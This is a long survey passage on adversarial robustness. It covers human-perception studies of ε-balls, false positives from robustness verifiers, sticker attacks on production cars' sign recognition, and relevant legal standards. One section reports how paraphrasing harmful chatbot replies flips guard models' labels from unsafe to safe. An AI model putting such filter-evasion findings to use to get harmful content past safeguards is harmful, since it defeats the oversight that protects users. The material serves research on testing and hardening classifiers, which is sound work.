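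| L∞ | Cat | Square of 101 × 101 pixels, 12 | Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels, 35 |

Another comparison rules out every Lp norm at once. If a pattern changes s colour values by a steps each, its size is

$$\|x' - x\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

Two patterns with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. But in the cat image, changing 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 steps when the values were at scattered points and 37 when they were around the eyes.

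A larger change can be harder to see. In the panda picture, people noticed a change to the central square at an average of 6.5 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.9. The whole-picture change includes the change to the square, so at equal strength it is at least as large in every norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

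They also tried measures designed for comparing images, including one based on brightness, contrast and local structure, and another based on the distance between a neural network's internal features. None matched people's judgements. The L3 norm came closest, but it varied considerably from pattern to pattern.

An L∞ ball can therefore include changes that people see and exclude changes that they miss. The median for the panda's central square was 6 steps, so at least half the participants could see a change smaller than 8/255, a common choice of ε for CIFAR-10. Yet many participants never noticed a change of 128 steps to a single colour value, which lies far outside that ball.

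The participants knew to expect a change and could look back at the original, so people who see only the altered picture would probably miss more changes. The study also used only three photographs. Even a visible change doesn't weaken the verifier's argument if people still give the picture the same label.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for changes to an input that alter the label people give it but not the label the model gives it. They call the changed inputs invariance adversarial examples.

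Their algorithm took a handwritten digit from the MNIST test set and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. The algorithm produced 100 images for each norm, and one of the researchers made others by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an image as relabelled if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

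| Limit on the change (brightness from 0 to 1) | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |
| Few pixels, changed by any amount | Algorithm | 55% |

In the last row, the successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness does not explain the results.

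The researchers also tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm altered by up to 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps its original label even on images where people no longer think that label is right.

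Training a model to resist small changes made this problem worse. Of the algorithm's images that people relabelled at 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new label to 51%, while a model designed to be robust gave it to 8%. These percentages come from only about 37 images, but agreement with people also fell as the training ε increased across a series of adversarially trained networks.

Even a network trained with ε = 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Those images are outside the range it trained on, so a proof at 0.2 would not cover them, but the training had made the network insensitive to larger changes as well.

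Standard accuracy tests do not reveal the fault because the test set contains no such images. The gap between collected images with different labels is not a safe guide to ε. In the MNIST training set this gap is 0.737, which seems to allow an ε of up to about 0.37, but people relabelled about a quarter of the deliberately altered digits at 0.3. People can read many digits that are missing from the dataset, and some of these are much closer to another class than any image in it.

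Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose that, under some measure, every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Then one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every digit perfectly, by choosing the label of the nearest example.

With any other measure, every choice of ε has one of two faults for some images. A small ε leaves out altered images that people would still label the same way, so the model may get those wrong. A larger ε includes images that people would label differently, and the model has to get those wrong to pass verification.

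The same conflict arises with photographs. In one example, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A model that labels the goldfinch correctly and keeps that label under every change of that size must mislabel the pineapple.

These percentages do not measure how common such images are within an ε-ball, because the researchers designed the images to change people's judgements. But a proof covers the whole ball, so even one such image makes the requirement wrong.

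### How well people read attacked photographs

MNIST experiments use large values of ε because models can be made robust to them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on images perturbed with a much smaller ε, the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They first trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. This was the best result on the benchmark at publication. Like any accuracy measured only with attacks, it is an upper limit on the network's robustness.

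Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong and their originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can describe pictures, also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people were right about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous and untested. The researchers also extrapolated from their training runs and predicted that networks' accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training.

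The attack accounts for only about six of the missing ten points. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion, people must also have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to read even when unaltered.

The attack searched for changes that would mislead the network. Changes chosen to mislead people might do more damage, so 90% is not a limit on how badly an attack could affect them.

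The researchers classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. For 39% of the 727, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, such as "dog" for a picture that had originally shown a horse. If the correct label is the one people give, the network was right about these roughly 280 images, but the benchmark counted its answers as errors.

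Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The result matters for verification because these images lie inside the ε-ball that a verifier checks. For at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the ball of radius 8/255 contains a picture that the raters could not reliably recognise as the original class. A model can be proved robust on such a ball only if it still gives that picture the original label. The true share may be higher, since nobody rated the other 7,371 attacked images, or lower, since a panel larger than three colleagues might recognise more of the pictures.

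### Auditing a verifier's counterexamples

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined the counterexamples that a verifier reports. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images each of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested three MNIST networks at ε = 0.03 and 0.05, and three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03.

A counterexample counts here as a false positive if the model's new label is acceptable for the altered image. In one case, the original image was a 0 that also looked like a 6, and the model switched from "0" to "6".

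The verifier produced thousands of counterexamples, too many for people to inspect, so the researchers used panels of other neural networks to judge them, with nine networks for digits and thirteen for photographs. They normally accepted any label that about 30% of the panel predicted. The researchers then checked the panel's decisions by hand for one network in each dataset.

| Networks and ε | Counterexamples | False positives, panel | False positives, after manual check |
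|---|---|---|---|
| First MNIST network, 0.03 | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| All MNIST networks, both values of ε | 3,320 | 190 (5.7%) | – |
| First CIFAR-10 network, 0.03 | 615 | 12 (1.95%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| All CIFAR-10 networks, 0.03 | 2,231 | 75 (3.4%) | – |

The paper gives false-positive rates of 6.9% and 1.95% for the two datasets, but these apply only to the first network for each. Its figure of 12.86% for the manual check on MNIST is also inconsistent with its counts. The panel flagged 48 of the 695 counterexamples as false positives, but 13 of those were flagged wrongly and another 44 were missed. The corrected total is 48 − 13 + 44 = 79, or 11.4%, which is consistent with the paper's figure of 88.63% for genuine errors.

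The panel was a poor substitute for people. It missed 44 of the 79 false positives on the first MNIST network and 27 of the 35 on the first CIFAR-10 network, so the rates for all the networks are probably too low.

The false positives on MNIST have a different cause from the images that Tramèr and colleagues made. Changing each pixel by 0.03 does little to a clear digit, but in the examples that Afzal and colleagues show, the original was already ambiguous, so a smaller ε would not remove the disagreement.

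Their remedy is to let the model use any label that is acceptable for the original. The panel assigns the original image x a set of labels E(x), and the verifier searches only for nearby inputs that the model labels outside this set. The model passes if

$$\hat{y}(x) \in E(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x') \in E(x)$$

On the first MNIST network, this rule reduced false positives from 79 of 695 counterexamples to 22 of 682, or 3.2%. The number of images the verifier proved robust rose by only 13, from 294 to 307. For most of the images whose counterexample had been a false positive, the verifier found another counterexample nearby that was harder to excuse.

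The remedy therefore produces more convincing counterexamples but rarely changes the verifier's result. For this network, false positives alone prevented verification for about 13 of the 1,000 images. This weakens the paper's claim that the usual test stops models that experts would trust from passing verification.

The remedy can also miss a real error, because the set E(x) comes from the original image but applies to the whole ball. If the original could be a 1 or a 7, but a nearby image is clearly a 1, the model can label the nearby image "7" and still pass.

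The CIFAR-10 audit and the study by Bartoldson and colleagues used almost the same ε but got different results. People could excuse 5.7% of the counterexamples in the audit, while 28% of the successful attacks on the stronger network in the other study produced invalid images. The two studies define their categories differently, but the quality of the networks probably matters more. The verifier found a counterexample for 615 of the 667 images it tested on the first CIFAR-10 network, and many of these were mistakes that no person would make. A stronger network makes fewer such mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining failures are on images that people also find difficult. As models improve, robustness tests should therefore produce fewer counterexamples, but a larger proportion of false alarms.

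### Whether people's labels stay fixed

All these comparisons treat human judgement as a fixed standard. Several experiments have tested whether the changes that mislead networks can influence people too.

In the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Some images were changed by up to 32/255 to make ten neural networks misclassify them. The researchers had added a layer to each network that blurred its input much as the eye does, so that the changes would rely on details people can see.

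For comparison, participants also saw images with the same change applied upside down, so that it was the same size but no longer lined up with the picture. They made more errors when the change was the right way up.

In another part of the experiment, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Elsayed and colleagues found that people chose the intended class more often than chance, and that this effect was significant in their quicker responses but not in their slower ones.

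Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind measured these effects in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In an experiment with the same design, also with 38 people, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down change. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still misclassified 13.5% of the altered images, compared with 8.9% of the comparison images. The researchers acknowledge that such a large change may have hidden parts of the animal.

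They therefore ran three experiments with smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The last column shows how far above 50% their rate of choosing the image the networks would favour was, as a 95% confidence interval over all sizes of change.

| Participants | The two copies | Bias above 50% |
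|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and one altered to look less like a cat | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards a third class | 5 to 7 points |

In the third experiment, people chose the intended image on 52% of trials at 2/255, while a neural network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable but much smaller. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

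Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give to a wide range of these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement, which fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

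The third DeepMind experiment is harder to explain this way. People's choices between the same two images depended on which class the question named, so people were not just picking the more distorted picture.

None of this shows that small changes alter the labels people give to clear images. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single altered image showed, people made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16/255. The consistency argument requires people to give both images the same label, and they can do that even if they slightly prefer one image in a forced choice.

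The preference matters more for borderline images. Suppose 51% of people read a digit as a 1 and 49% read it as a 7. A shift of two points would make "7" the majority label. Labelling by majority would then give different labels to two images that look the same. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring 70% agreement, which leaves both images unlabelled.

The results also complicate the test for whether two images are indistinguishable. A person may say that two images look identical and still choose between them slightly better than chance over many trials, so asking "Can you see a difference?" may miss differences that a more sensitive test would detect. That question is usually enough for choosing labels, because the differences it misses are too weak to change what people think the picture shows.

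The standard must also specify viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues considered whether their changes to an image had fooled people or changed its true class. They concluded that the changes had fooled people, because viewers with unlimited time generally gave the same labels as before. They therefore treated unhurried judgement as the correct standard for deciding whether a hurried judgement was wrong.

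The same reasoning cannot settle the case of the CIFAR-10 horse that became a dog, because the raters had as long as they wanted. If unhurried judgement defines the correct label, the picture now shows a dog. We would need another standard, such as what the camera originally photographed, to say that the raters were fooled. Elsayed and colleagues likewise note that future attempts to fool people with no time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels.

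### Which ε and which images

For clear handwritten digits, an L∞ limit of 0.03 seems small enough, and 0.3 is too large. The studies leave a gap between 0.05 and 0.3, which includes the common choice of 0.1. That value may well be safe, but showing that it matches human judgement would require a separate test with people. Ambiguous digits need a set of acceptable labels whatever the limit, or should be left out of the test.

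For CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 is already too large for some images. It is still a useful benchmark for weak networks, whose mistakes are mostly obvious, but it cannot justify requiring a model to be robust on every image. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, so the larger values used in some research are clearly unsuitable.

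For larger photographs, the DeepMind experiments do not establish that 16/255 is a safe radius for verification. People made few errors at that size, but the changes they saw were designed to influence networks, and an ε-ball also contains changes designed to influence people. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

A single ε also suits a whole dataset poorly, because some images are much closer than others to something people would label differently. A tester could instead search for the smallest change to each image that makes a panel of people relabel it, and set that image's ε well below the size of that change. The margin has to be wide because the search can miss smaller changes. At the same limit of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm changed people's labels for 37% of its digits, while a researcher using an image editor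 changed them for 88%.

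## How label changes on near-identical inputs cause harm in use

A label change causes harm only when someone or something acts on the wrong label. An input can cross a nearby decision boundary because an attacker altered it or because lighting, sensors or measurements vary. Average accuracy may not reveal the problem before release, and a human reviewer may miss it afterwards.

### When an attacker chooses the change

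An attacker needs a way to alter the input, a way to find a change that works, and something to gain. An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel. A change to a road sign has to work at different distances, from different angles and in different daylight, so attackers use stickers that people can see.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published sticker attacks on four production cars from best-selling US brands. The stickers were meant to stop the cars from recognising STOP and 25 mph signs. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two public models and then checked whether the stickers also fooled the cars.

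Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved the same car and a STOP sign, it missed the sign every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacks were not designed for.

Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after it had been in view for one second. They kept it there for at least a minute while the researchers hid the sign, and deleted it only after driving past its position. This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a car reads a sign ten times, and an attack succeeds on each reading with an independent probability of one half. The attack must succeed all ten times to hide a real sign, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but only once to fake a sign, which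 has a probability of 1,023 in 1,024.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without the memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the STOP signs had it.

Reading the sign repeatedly helps little if the sticker fools the car from every distance. A map that records the STOP sign would expose the error, unless the attacker can alter the map too. An attentive driver would also see the sign, but a driverless car doesn't have one.

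Medical images are files, so an attacker could make much smaller changes to them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an analysis in which changes of ε = 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker would need access to the file between the scanner and the model. Running the model again on the altered file would repeat the error, but a new scan would probably expose it.

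### When ordinary variation crosses the boundary

Normal variation in an input causes harm only if it is large enough to move the input across the decision boundary and the system acts on the wrong label before a better reading replaces it. A nearby boundary is not enough on its own, because random noise seldom moves an input in the direction where the boundary is closest.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) measured how often a traffic sign's label changes as a car drives towards it. They annotated 50,732 frames of video from an Indian city and built a system that tracks each sign and classifies it on every third frame. The system locks a label when at least three of the last five readings agree on it with enough confidence, and then changes it only on strong contrary evidence. The table compares this system with simpler versions.

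| Version | Consecutive frames where the label changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | – | 64.75% |
| Voting without locking | 2.23% | 65.17% |
| Locking the first confident reading | 1.24% | 62.64% |
| Voting and locking | 0.69% | 75.33% |

For a sign visible in 60 consecutive frames, a rate of 2.23% means about 1.3 label changes, and a rate of 0.69% means about 0.4. Locking the first confident reading keeps labels steadier than voting alone, but it is less accurate because it also preserves early mistakes.

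Combining readings does not help every system. When Mishra and colleagues added their tracking, voting and filtering to an existing sign recogniser, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%. Time to collect readings is also limited. At 71 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres between readings, so a sign visible for two to three seconds is read 10 to 15 times. A sign at a motorway exit may pass out of view before the system has enough readings.

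The study measures unstable labels in use. Successive frames can differ in blur, glare and distance, so they are not always near-identical, and some of these differences would lie far outside a small ε-ball.

A study of eye images has the same limitation. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to detect plus disease, a widening and twisting of the retinal blood vessels that helps doctors decide when to treat premature babies. They used 634 images of 30 infants for training and 98 images of eight others for testing.

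The researchers arranged each eye's images in their recorded order and compared neighbouring images. Depending on the network, the label changed in 11 to 18 of the 84 pairs, or 13% to 21%. The images in a pair could differ in focus, lighting, angle and how much of the retina they covered. The records did not show which images came from the same visit, so the eye itself may have changed between images in some pairs. The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few infants.

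The results for one of the networks, at its usual threshold of 0.5, show how much depends on the choice of image.

| Infant | Plus disease | Images | Labelled as diseased | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | Yes | 20 | 5 | 0.312 |
| P02 | Yes | 30 | 28 | 0.802 |
| P03 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.294 |
| P07 | No | 9 | 1 | 0.249 |
| Four others | No | 38 | 0 | 0.029 to 0.060 |

A clinic that used one random image of P01 would miss the disease three times out of four. Averaging the scores of all the images or taking a majority vote would miss it every time, because most of the images get the wrong label. Treating any positive image as a warning would catch P01 but also raise a false alarm for P07.

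Testing whether a model's readings are repeatable requires a new image. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental studies, notes that a model returns the same output when it receives the same file again, though rounding can cause exceptions. None of the studies it covers tested whether the output stayed the same on a freshly taken X-ray.

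Some variation affects every new image in the same way. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports that manufacturers of mammography machines use their own image-processing software, with different versions and settings that may change over time. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long. If a software update moves a patient's image across the model's decision boundary, a second image from the same machine will probably cross it too, though an image from a different machine might not.

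A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. A map can supply a speed limit when glare hides the sign, but two cameras that feed the same network may produce the same mistake. Disagreement between sensors reveals an error but not which sensor is wrong, so the system still needs a safe way to respond.

### What average accuracy conceals

In a two-class test, every label change either spoils a correct answer or repairs a wrong one. If a small alteration to n inputs spoils some answers and repairs others, then

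$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{spoiled}}{n}$$

Changes that make correct labels wrong and changes that make wrong labels correct can cancel out in a system's accuracy. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening* (2026) reports that blurring the images given to a system that screens people for obstructive sleep apnoea changed its accuracy little, but 63 of the 642 people received a different label. If the blur had made 33 correct labels wrong and 30 wrong labels correct, accuracy would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

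A system can cause harm if the people who approve it look only at its accuracy and the clinic then treats each label as reliable. Testers can avoid this by taking two images of each person and counting how often the label changes between them. A separate diagnostic test can then show which label was right.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. It applies small changes in exposure, colour balance and compression, and separates those that alter a model's answer from those that do not. For medical images, it varies display settings, focus and the rotation of the detector. It then measures whether a correction method restores the altered answers without disturbing the stable ones, which a single average would not show.

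### What a human reviewer can catch

A reviewer can catch a wrong label without noticing the change that caused it, for example when an altered picture of a panda is labelled "wombat". Reviewers miss the error when they cannot judge the label from the input, trust the model too much, or never see the input.

The last case arises when specialists check only the images that a model flags, so nobody checks an image whose label changes from "diseased" to "healthy". In the eye study, the network in the table missed 18 of the 51 images from infants with plus disease. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0184 reduced the misses to one, but specialists would then have had to review 75 of the 98 images, including 25 from infants without the disease.

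Reviewing the same image may not be enough either. Kian Ara and colleagues asked two ophthalmologists to grade 30 single images. Of the 18 from infants with plus disease, one ophthalmologist graded 14 as healthy and the other 17. Each was consistent, giving the same grade both times to all ten images they saw twice. The infants' diagnoses came from their full sets of images, and a single image often did not show enough. In these cases, seeing another view of the eye would help more than getting a second opinion on the same image.

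This also makes the count of label changes between neighbouring images harder to interpret. If a network labels one image "diseased" and the next "healthy", the labels conflict as diagnoses of the infant, but both may be correct for the images themselves.

People are better at noticing attacks that do not keep every pixel close to its original value. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 participants. Three attacks changed the colours in a photograph, and three used an image generator to alter it. Participants rated pictures on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", and each attack produced changes they could detect. However, they knew that some pictures were modified, and a moderator or radiologist who is not looking for alterations might notice fewer of them.

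### What replaces "indistinguishable" for text

Two texts can count as equivalent for a reader in three ways:

- **Same appearance.** Characters from different alphabets can look alike on the screen but have different codes in the computer. This is the closest match to indistinguishable images, although it depends on the font.
- **Same reading despite a visible change.** A reader may notice an extra space or a misspelling and still read the sentence as intended.
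- **Same meaning after rewording.** The texts look different, but the difference does not matter for the task.

A tester can list look-alike characters, and software can convert them to a standard form before they reach the model. Spelling changes are harder to limit because the number of characters changed is a poor guide to the change in meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter. A safe limit on spelling changes therefore has to depend on the words, while testers can at least try the same pixel limit on every image in a dataset.

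There is no obvious way to measure how far a reworded sentence is from the original. People can disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the answer depends on the purpose. Small changes in meaning can also add up over a chain of paraphrases, just as small changes to pixels can turn an image of a 1 into a 7.

Proving that near-identical inputs get the same label is also harder for text than for images. Pixel values form a continuous range that a verifier can enclose between bounds, while texts are separate items. If 20 words in a reply each have four acceptable substitutes, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can sometimes bound all of them together without listing them, but a free paraphrase also changes the sentence's length and word order, so no fixed list of substitutes covers it. Language models also split text into short pieces called tokens,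 and an extra space can change the split and give the network a different sequence of inputs.

### How rewording affects safety filters

Many chatbots use a guard model, a second model that checks replies for harmful content. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open-source guard models on reworded replies. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and then removed those it classified as changing the meaning. Each guard model gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

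The researchers called an original reply confidently unsafe if it scored 0.25 or less, confidently safe if it scored 0.75 or more, and ambiguous if it scored in between. The table gives the percentage of replies in each group where at least one paraphrase changed the label.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
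| LLaMA Guard, 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column matters most for safety because those changes turn "unsafe" into "safe". The share of paraphrases that pass the filter can be much lower than these figures. For example, if a reply has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 5% chance of changing the label, at least one will do so 40% of the time. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some groups contained few replies.

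Some of the label changes may have been correct, since a milder paraphrase of a harmful reply might deserve the label "safe". On a standard test, more than 90% of the pairs that the judging model rated as very similar really were. But if one accepted paraphrase in ten had a different meaning, about 65% of replies with ten paraphrases would have at least one such paraphrase.

Examples that people checked are more convincing. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The sentences differ slightly in meaning, but both are harmless refusals and should be labelled safe.

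Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all versions of a reply a similar score. When the target was the average score, which rewards only consistency, labels changed less often, but the models became less accurate and tended to rate everything as safer. A more cautious target worked better. For the larger Granite Guardian, the average rate of label changes fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on a separate human-labeled set rose from 80.8% to 82.9%.

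The improvement did not fully extend to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the same model, the share of confidently safe replies whose label changed in these styles rose from 18.9% to 26.9% after training.

A changed label causes harm if the reworded reply is still dangerous and reaches someone who can use it. A filter could score several paraphrases of each reply and use the lowest safety score, but this would take more computation and block more harmless replies. A second filter built on a different model might catch some of the errors. A person who read the reply would often recognise the danger, because the meaning is still visible, but nobody can read every reply from a widely used chatbot.

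### Are worst-case small changes too rare to matter?

Critics can argue that research on tiny worst-case changes focuses on the wrong failures. Ordinary variation seldom changes an input in the worst direction, and most of the sticker attacks on production cars failed. Larger differences between the training data and the conditions of use cause heavy losses without any attacker.

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that a skin-lesion classifier had a macro-F1 score of 74.3% on images from the same sources as its training data, but only 54.9% on smartphone photographs from another collection. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight. Mishra and colleagues tested three earlier traffic-sign systems, which also lost 20 to 30 percentage points on a standard detection score when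 they moved from still images to video. A proof that covers one brightness step around each training image would not have predicted either result.

The main reply is that attackers do not choose inputs at random. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter and an attacker can make 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. The overall failure rate in the car tests was also low, but two of the attacks on STOP signs worked every time against one car. An attacker targeting that model of car would care about that result rather than the average across all four cars.

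Even without an attacker, rare errors add up when a system is widely used. If a million cars each read 100 signs a day, an error rate of one in a million produces 100 errors a day. Most of these may do no harm if later readings correct them, so the more important rate is how often the whole system acts on a wrong label.

The objection is strongest for systems that nobody has a reason to attack. A hospital with secure image files would probably learn more from testing with new scanners and repeated images than from proving robustness to tiny arbitrary changes. The objection is weakest for filters against spam, malware and harmful content, because people actively try to get the wrong label from them. Even for these filters, robustness to small changes in pixels or spelling covers only some of the changes an attacker could make.

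### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they also need protection against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). The Article covers both accidental variation and attacks, but it does not specify a norm, a value of ε or a required share of robust inputs, and it does not require a formal proof.

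An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval law.

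ISO/IEC 24029 is a voluntary international standard series on the robustness of neural networks, so it doesn't cover tree ensembles. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The developer states a property, such as stability, which includes local robustness, and the range of inputs over which it should hold, then checks whether the property holds. The developer must choose the range and justify it for the task.

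The developer can also decide which label changes are dangerous. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label instead of every change. Their example is a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. If a car relies on this prediction before handing control back to the driver, the dangerous mistake is to label a slow driver "fast". A verifier could try to prove that this cannot happen within ε of a known slow case, while allowing a change from "slow" to "medium".

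Verified regions have also been suggested as a check while a system is running. The system could accept a label if the input falls inside a verified region and otherwise ask for another reading or a human decision. This would be practical only if the regions covered enough ordinary inputs. A car that needs to brake immediately may also not have time for another reading or a human decision.
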